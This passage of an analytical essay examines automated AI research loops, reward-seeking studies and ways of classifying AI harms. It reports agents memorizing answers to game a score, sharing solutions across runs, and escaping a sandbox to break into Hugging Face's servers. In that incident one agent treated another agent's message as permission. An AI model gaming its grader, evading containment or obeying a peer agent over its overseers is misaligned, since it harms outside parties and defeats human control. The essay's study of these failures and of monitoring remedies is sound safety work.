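In a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the 258 recordings and scored the finished programs on them. They stopped printing the correct answers, told both agents about the hidden recordings, and isolated each run from the others. Codex no longer wrote memorized verse numbers into its programs.

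On the hidden recordings, Codex's programs had an average error of 0.085 in identifying and splitting verses, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code's. The researchers had expected Codex's programs to do worse than Claude Code's on new recordings, or at least to lose most of their lead. Although Codex had memorized answers when it could, it also found a slightly better general method when memorizing wasn't possible. Its extra work on the visible recordings neither helped nor hurt its results on the hidden ones.

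The full score reversed the ranking, mainly because only two of the hidden recordings were not recitations. One Codex program wrongly accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error and raised Codex's average to 0.251. This single mistake outweighed everything else in the comparison. Whether it should count that much depends on how much such a mistake harms the app's users, which the score's designers had not settled.

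The best program was still a large improvement over the software the developers had built by hand over several months. Its error on the hidden recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the older software, which it has since replaced in the app. The older software was not designed for this score, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and agents. But it shows that an unsupervised loop can do valuable work when people have set a reasonable target beforehand.

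The second study changed four things at once, so it cannot show which of them stopped the memorization. Withholding the answers probably mattered more than telling the agents about the hidden set, because it left them much less to memorize. The researchers also learned that instructions would not be enough to keep runs separate. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read another agent's unfinished solution, and Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs". The researchers then gave each run a fresh copy of the project with no history. Approving each of the agents' edits might also have worked here, but it would have taken people much more work than this careful preparation did.

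### When does the score become the model's own goal?

Codex was instructed to lower a score, so its behaviour doesn't prove that it would pursue good scores without being told to. A more worrying possibility is that training gives a model a general tendency to seek high scores from its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, even on tasks where nobody has asked for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

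Ordinary tests cannot reveal the tendency. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
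2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

For a behaviour f, the measurement is:

`gap = rate of f when the grader rewards it and the other authority opposes it − rate of f when the preferences are swapped`

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents must mention both authorities, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably assume users want the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority, and the method identified the right authority in each case.

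They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
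|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents. The large gap therefore comes mainly from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The developers could make this model honest, but its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

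Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. Metric gaming that a developer misses during training may therefore make a model more inclined to please graders in general.

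These versions of o3 lacked safety training, so the figures don't apply to the model OpenAI released. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with saved versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Even a clear result would not show whether the model has a goal in the ordinary sense. Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that does what its grader rewards in order to protect some other aim. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, adds that a "motivation" can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code, with no long-term plan behind it.

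An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the tendency can stay confined to certain situations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed training tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the regular model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its developers' control, unless the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This is limited reassurance about automation loops, because a loop that keeps or discards each result by its score is a graded task throughout.

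Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback, takes a stronger view in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. The o3 results support the first part of this argument for one training run, but the Olmo result and Anthropic's experiment are reasons not to assume that it holds for every model and situation.

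### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

An interest in graders can spread even if developers don't reward it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in a quarter of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that think about the grader rises from 25 percent to 33 percent after one round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in a small simulated learner. Traits that tended to accompany success became more common even though the reward didn't depend on them, and traits that accompanied failure became rarer. A trait that appeared in no attempts could not spread.

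More varied training tasks may also favor the general habit of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that work for only one type of task. If a training run has 1,000 practice problems of one type, a trick for that type and the general habit each have 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If the problems are split evenly among 100 types, the trick has only ten chances, but the general habit still has 1,000.

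Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, turns such arguments into a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

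A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument assumes a habit learned on one type of task carries over to the others. If the model learned to think about the grader separately for each type, the habit would lose its advantage. Good general habits, such as checking one's work, should also benefit from variety, so the argument doesn't show that reward-seeking will win out over them. But the argument does complicate the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, which is to train it on a wider range of examples, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader would do well on all of them.

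### How much direction people still give

Developers have a practical interest in removing people from this work, but Google DeepMind, at least, still depends on them. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the laboratory's own figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. The share of changes that people delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

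The 88 percent appears to cover everything outside that fully delegated share, so it may include changes in which a person corrected a single line. It also counts pieces of code, and choosing a research direction may involve very little code. The report's evidence on that choice is less precise but more relevant. Based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, it describes people as essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run failed. The respondents may be right, but they were judging the value of their own work.

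Two measurements are too few to predict how fast delegation will grow. The fully delegated share would reach half of all changes in about three and a half years if it kept rising by 0.9 percentage points a month, but in about 15 months if it kept growing by the same proportion each month. The figures also don't show whether the human contributions improved the code. DeepMind could test this by leaving a random selection of low-risk changes entirely to agents, then comparing the errors that appeared later with those in similar changes that people contributed to.

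The experiments give clearer evidence about a few human decisions than about others. Detailed direction at the start and advice during a stalled run both produced harder benchmarks in AutoBenchmark. Redesigning the score and its data ended the memorization in the Quran project. Neither study isolates the effect of a human stopping rule or of having a person accept each result. The long runs by Ning and colleagues and by the Athanor team succeeded with little intervention, but neither study included a matching run with more intervention.

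Researchers have also tested good direction more than bad direction. The advice in AutoBenchmark came from people who knew the subject. A detailed specification from someone who misunderstood the subject might have produced a worse benchmark than no direction, especially if the agent followed it closely. To test this, Li and colleagues could give the same agent specifications from experts and novices, run each several times on one subject, and have independent reviewers judge the benchmarks without knowing whether an expert or a novice had directed each one.

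## Is the harm misuse, accident, misalignment or structural?

When a novice writes a bad specification for a benchmark, the loop wastes a few hours of computing. If the loop can trade on a stock exchange or reach other companies' servers, a mistake can do damage that somebody has to repair. People may then blame the user, the engineers, the system itself or the pressures on the people involved, and each diagnosis suggests a different remedy.

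### Motives, care and incentives

By 2019, most analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division draws attention only to the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, and they distinguish the three by what would have had to change to prevent the harm:

- **Misuse.** The user would have needed different motives, or no access to the system.
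- **Accident.** An engineer would have needed more patience, skill or caution.
- **Structure.** The incentives would have needed to change for everyone, because the risk would have stayed about the same if only one person had behaved differently.

Their main example is a crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

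A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressures. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that technical improvements alone are not enough. One crash cannot show how strong the pressures were. That would require comparing several self-driving teams to see whether those under less pressure kept their safety systems on.

Suppose five companies run similar loops, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident is 41 percent. If one company makes its loop safe, the chance falls to 34 percent, but it returns to 41 percent if a newcomer with a 10 percent risk takes over that company's customers. A rule that halved the risk at all five companies would reduce the chance of an incident to 23 percent.

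Incentives can matter in any kind of case, so *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that develops the idea, treats structure as a way of looking at a risk rather than as a separate category. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but we can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular harm. The Uber crash, for example, can be partly an accident and partly the result of competition.

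### Where misalignment fits

Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify damage done by a system pursuing an unintended goal as an accident, rather than giving misalignment its own category.

This makes the category very broad. A laboratory robot with a software fault will repeat its mistake until somebody fixes the fault. If version C of the molecule program has come to reward molecules that merely pass the test, it may look for another way to pass when the chemist blocks the first. Kenton and colleagues' causal test can distinguish these cases because only version C changes its behaviour to keep getting the same result.

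To classify a real case, it helps to ask who chose the harmful target, who could have stopped the system, and what adapted while it ran.

### A harmful target that people chose

Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) warned in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that someone could use a program for designing medicines to design poisons. They had tried this by making the program reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, the program generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, in under six hours. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the demonstration shows how easily a person can redirect such a search but not how toxic the new molecules would be.

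The researchers chose the target themselves, to warn others, and could have stopped at any time. The program adapted only to the score they gave it. If a poisoner had done the same, the harm would have been misuse. Better engineering would have made it worse, since a more accurate program would find more effective poisons.

Harm may stop counting as misuse as people hand over more of the six decisions involved in setting a target. Suppose the chemist asks version C for an antibiotic, and its rewritten score happens to favour compounds that damage the kidneys. She can't see the problem, so she approves each batch. She didn't choose the harmful target, so the result is an accident, and possibly misalignment.

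Suppose a poisoner asks version C for something lethal. The program writes the score, sets the constraints and picks the experiments, and his approvals are as nominal as hers. The harm is still misuse, because he chose the goal and a person with different motives would not have caused it. Someone can hand over five of the six decisions and still misuse a system if the harmful goal is his own.

Misuse can also happen without malice. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files, though the company disputes this. If the former employees are right, the software did what managers wanted, so the harm was misuse rather than an accident. Reducing the doctors' approval to a formality would have been part of that misuse.

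### A trading loss without a learned goal

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings:

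1. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's features but left the code in place.
2. In 2005 it moved the function that told this feature to stop once an order was complete. Nobody retested the feature.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August the signal meant to activate the new software switched on the old feature on the eighth server. The server kept sending orders, however many had already gone through.

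In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Nobody chose this target, and the router did not adapt. Knight had written a sensible stopping rule but accidentally disconnected it, so when another part of its system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, that information never reached the router. A program that adjusted its actions to fill the orders would have stopped once it had filled them.

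Several people could, in principle, have stopped the losses. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Staff had until the market opened at 9:30 to find the fault, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff used a monitoring tool and saw a huge position building up, but the tool did not display the firm's limits and could not stop orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

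When staff intervened, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old feature there too and made the problem worse. They had the authority to act but did not understand the fault, so their presence gave little protection.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss, which makes this an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Time pressure may also have been a structural cause, since Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program that the SEC approved on 3 July and that began on 1 August, but the SEC's order does not show that Knight was in a hurry.

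### A test that reached another company's servers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At first this looked like an ordinary crime. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reported that Hugging Face informed law enforcement of the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI's test was the source.

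*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what its own agents did. The agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents that got stuck on a task found a way out of that environment, exchanged messages through a channel nobody had given them, and searched other companies' systems for solutions.

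The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. But some had read the public version of the grading code and told the others that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a requirement that did not exist. This shows that reward-seeking can cause harm even when the system is wrong about what its grader rewards.

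People chose the benchmark and its score, but the agents chose Hugging Face as a target. One agent recognized that the task did not cover harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated the message as authorization. The second agent had no authority to give permission, so its approval was even less meaningful than one from a tired person.

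Unlike Knight's router, these agents adapted. They divided up the work and shared what they found. OpenAI rebuilt the system that carried their messages before it understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents had a new channel the same day. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The choice of tasks also contributed. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI had given the agents a score to pursue but had not taught them well enough when to give up.

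OpenAI could have intervened earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour.

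After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

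A mistaken belief about the target explains one incident better than another. A research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but this never led it to stop. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the company was part of the exercise, but describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. If a model continues after its false belief is corrected, that belief cannot fully explain its behaviour.

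| Case | Who chose the harmful target? | Who could have stopped it? | What adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | The researchers, as a warning | The researchers, at any time | The program, to the score they gave it |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nobody | Staff, if they had understood the warnings | Nothing in the router |
| OpenAI's test, 2026 | The agents, while pursuing a score that people had set | OpenAI, with better monitoring | The agents' methods and division of labour |
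| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Claude, partly because of false instructions | Anthropic and Irregular, by checking the connection | Claude's methods; one model also stopped |

### Criminals who lose control and experts who knew the risk

Suppose a thief tells a group of coding agents to steal from a bank, and the agents shut down a hospital because its computers are useful for the attack. The theft is misuse. The harm to the hospital is an accident from the thief's point of view because he didn't intend it, but it would not have happened without his crime.

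In an online discussion of these categories, Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, considered a similar case, where someone tries to become a dictator using an AI system he cannot control. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the person's aims don't matter if he has no ability to achieve them. This is reasonable when the loss of control is total, but the thief still gets his money. Denying him access to agents would prevent both harms. Making the agents more obedient would protect the hospital but also help him steal more effectively.

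The opposite mixture occurs when well-meaning people launch a loop whose risks they know. Doan and Anderson interviewed Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind ExploitGym, for *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. He said the team had assumed that models would look for shortcuts and had built a mechanism to detect them. Models had cheated on the benchmark before but stayed inside the test environment. Cheating was therefore predictable, though an attack on another company was new to him.

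David Krueger, who led the earlier study of hidden incentives, thinks the usual terms, "misuse" and "accident", describe such cases badly. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, but its argument also applies to smaller harms. "Misuse" suggests that someone intends the harm, though almost nobody wants a catastrophe. Krueger says that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, because it suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. He believes most of the danger comes from people who accept some risk to others in return for a large personal benefit.

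Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when a company has released a product, calling the harm an "accident" often suggests that the company is to blame. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

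Much of this dispute concerns the connotations of a word. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that someone who drives with his eyes closed on a dare can "accidentally" hit a shop and deserve all the blame. But Krueger's complaint also has a practical side, because a label that covers both bad luck and recklessness leaves out what people knew. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing a scale from the law. Applied to a toxic gas that escapes from the chemist's automated laboratory, it looks like this:

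| Level | What the chemist wanted or knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | She wanted the gas to hurt someone |
| Oblique intent | She wanted only the compound but knew the gas would escape |
| Recklessness | She knew that it might escape |
| Negligence | She didn't know but should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected her to know |

On this scale, the Uber engineers were probably reckless, since they understood what an emergency brake is for. Knight was at least negligent. OpenAI is harder to place, because one team had seen warning signs that others did not know about or understand. The scale describes only what people knew, so we still have to ask what the system was doing. For example, a chemist could be equally negligent about a leaking valve and a program that had learned to hide its leaks.

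### Harm with no single responsible agent

Some harms might happen no matter what any one person knew. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

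Critch applies this to an imagined economy. Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow. Their human board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. The ending is the same in two other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do and one in which the banks automate too.

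Competition drives all three versions. Critch calls it a control loop. It resembles the outer loops that select among optimizers, because it keeps the companies that produce fastest and removes the rest. No company has to choose the final result. Critch sees giving each system better goals and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them as complementary remedies.

In another of Critch's stories, which concerns nominal approval, two countries build systems to detect an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers watch the screens, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A false alarm starts a war in both versions, because the officers' response was decided in advance. Critch accepts that this could be called an accident and that more reliable detectors would help. But he also considers the policy of answering threats with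 threats an essential cause, so he treats the labels as compatible.

These stories show that a structural failure is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Critch wrote every version to end the same way, so the shared ending is not evidence that real economies would end up there. He also cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes studying such dynamics by mapping them and running simulations and games, which could show whether the outcome stays the same when the participants change.

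*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a supplier to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, traced the 2026 testing breaches involving their models to a single issue. If changes at Irregular alone would have prevented all the breaches, they were one accident affecting four customers rather than evidence of a structural cause.

Later events suggest that the problem extends beyond one careless supplier. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October 2026, after a summer of public warnings, during tests that involved a different company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data. These incidents do not show that competition is to blame, because models from many developers may have become good enough, at about the same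 time, to hack their way out of weakly protected tests.

### Who is responsible for a nominal decision?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. When a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its maker and its operator may both lack that control, and then nobody can fairly be blamed. Version C seems to fit this description, since the chemist did not write the score and the score's developer never saw her project.

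The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road, but she had not turned off the car's automatic braking.

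Nominal approval makes both problems worse. If the chemist's review changes the outcome for only one batch in a hundred, she has little control over the other 99, even though she signs off on all of them. A company that blames her for every bad batch is using her as a crumple zone. This defence is weaker for Cigna's doctors, who could have opened the files and chose not to, if the former employees' account is right.

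One reply to Matthias is that whoever builds or launches a loop has chosen its target, so responsibility never disappears. This works well when a person wrote the score, but less well for version C, whose final score nobody chose. Even then, somebody decided to run a program that rewrites its own score, connected it to robots and chose who could switch it off. That person is responsible for taking the risk, even if she could not have predicted the particular result. Krueger similarly writes that failing to predict the exact failure is no excuse.

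In some cases, no one can fairly be blamed for the harm. A careful developer may cause a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the person who starts the loop may be a junior employee following instructions. A legislature can still decide in advance who will pay for the damage, whether or not anyone is at fault.

The SEC's rule for firms with direct access to the markets works partly in this way, by requiring the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, but it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error. The signatures did not prevent the loss, but the rule made the firm answerable for its controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first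 enforcement action under the rule.

That was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so the trading loss was a far stronger reason to be careful. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did some of their damage to another company, Hugging Face. A developer has less reason to prevent errors that partly harm others unless a law or contract makes it pay for the damage.

### What the label changes in practice

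If the main problem is misuse, the natural remedy is to limit access. A company could control who may change the score that molecule-design software optimizes, or refuse requests for toxic compounds. Such limits would not have helped at Knight or OpenAI, where authorized staff started the systems for legitimate reasons.

Accidents and misalignment call for different kinds of engineering. At Knight, installing the new software on the server that lacked it would have ended the problem. At OpenAI, closing one route left the agents free to find another. The company has therefore strengthened its test environments and is training its models to recognize impossible tasks and stop. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within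 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Half an hour may be quick enough for an intrusion that unfolds over days, but at Knight's average rate of loss, it would have cost about $300 million. A trading firm therefore needs limits that stop orders automatically. A company that treats a failure as an isolated accident may fix only the part that broke. Knight had received a warning ten months before this loss, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

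Addressing structural causes requires rules that bind all competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect this to be easier within a country, where legislatures and courts can regulate companies and make them liable, than between countries, which have no common authority. After two outside testers reported further incidents with its models, OpenAI called for the industry to develop testing standards together. A shared standard would let a company test more carefully without falling behind rivals that also have to meet it.

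The remedies can conflict. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the break-in by arguing that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions. Someone worried mainly about misuse would want to keep models restricted, because attackers could use them too. The break-in does not settle the disagreement, since it involved neither a malicious user nor a defender who lacked access to a model.

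Categories also determine which events a law covers. On 23 July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report certain serious events, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a structured test and did its damage outside, so OpenAI might not have had to report it even if it was serious enough to qualify. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
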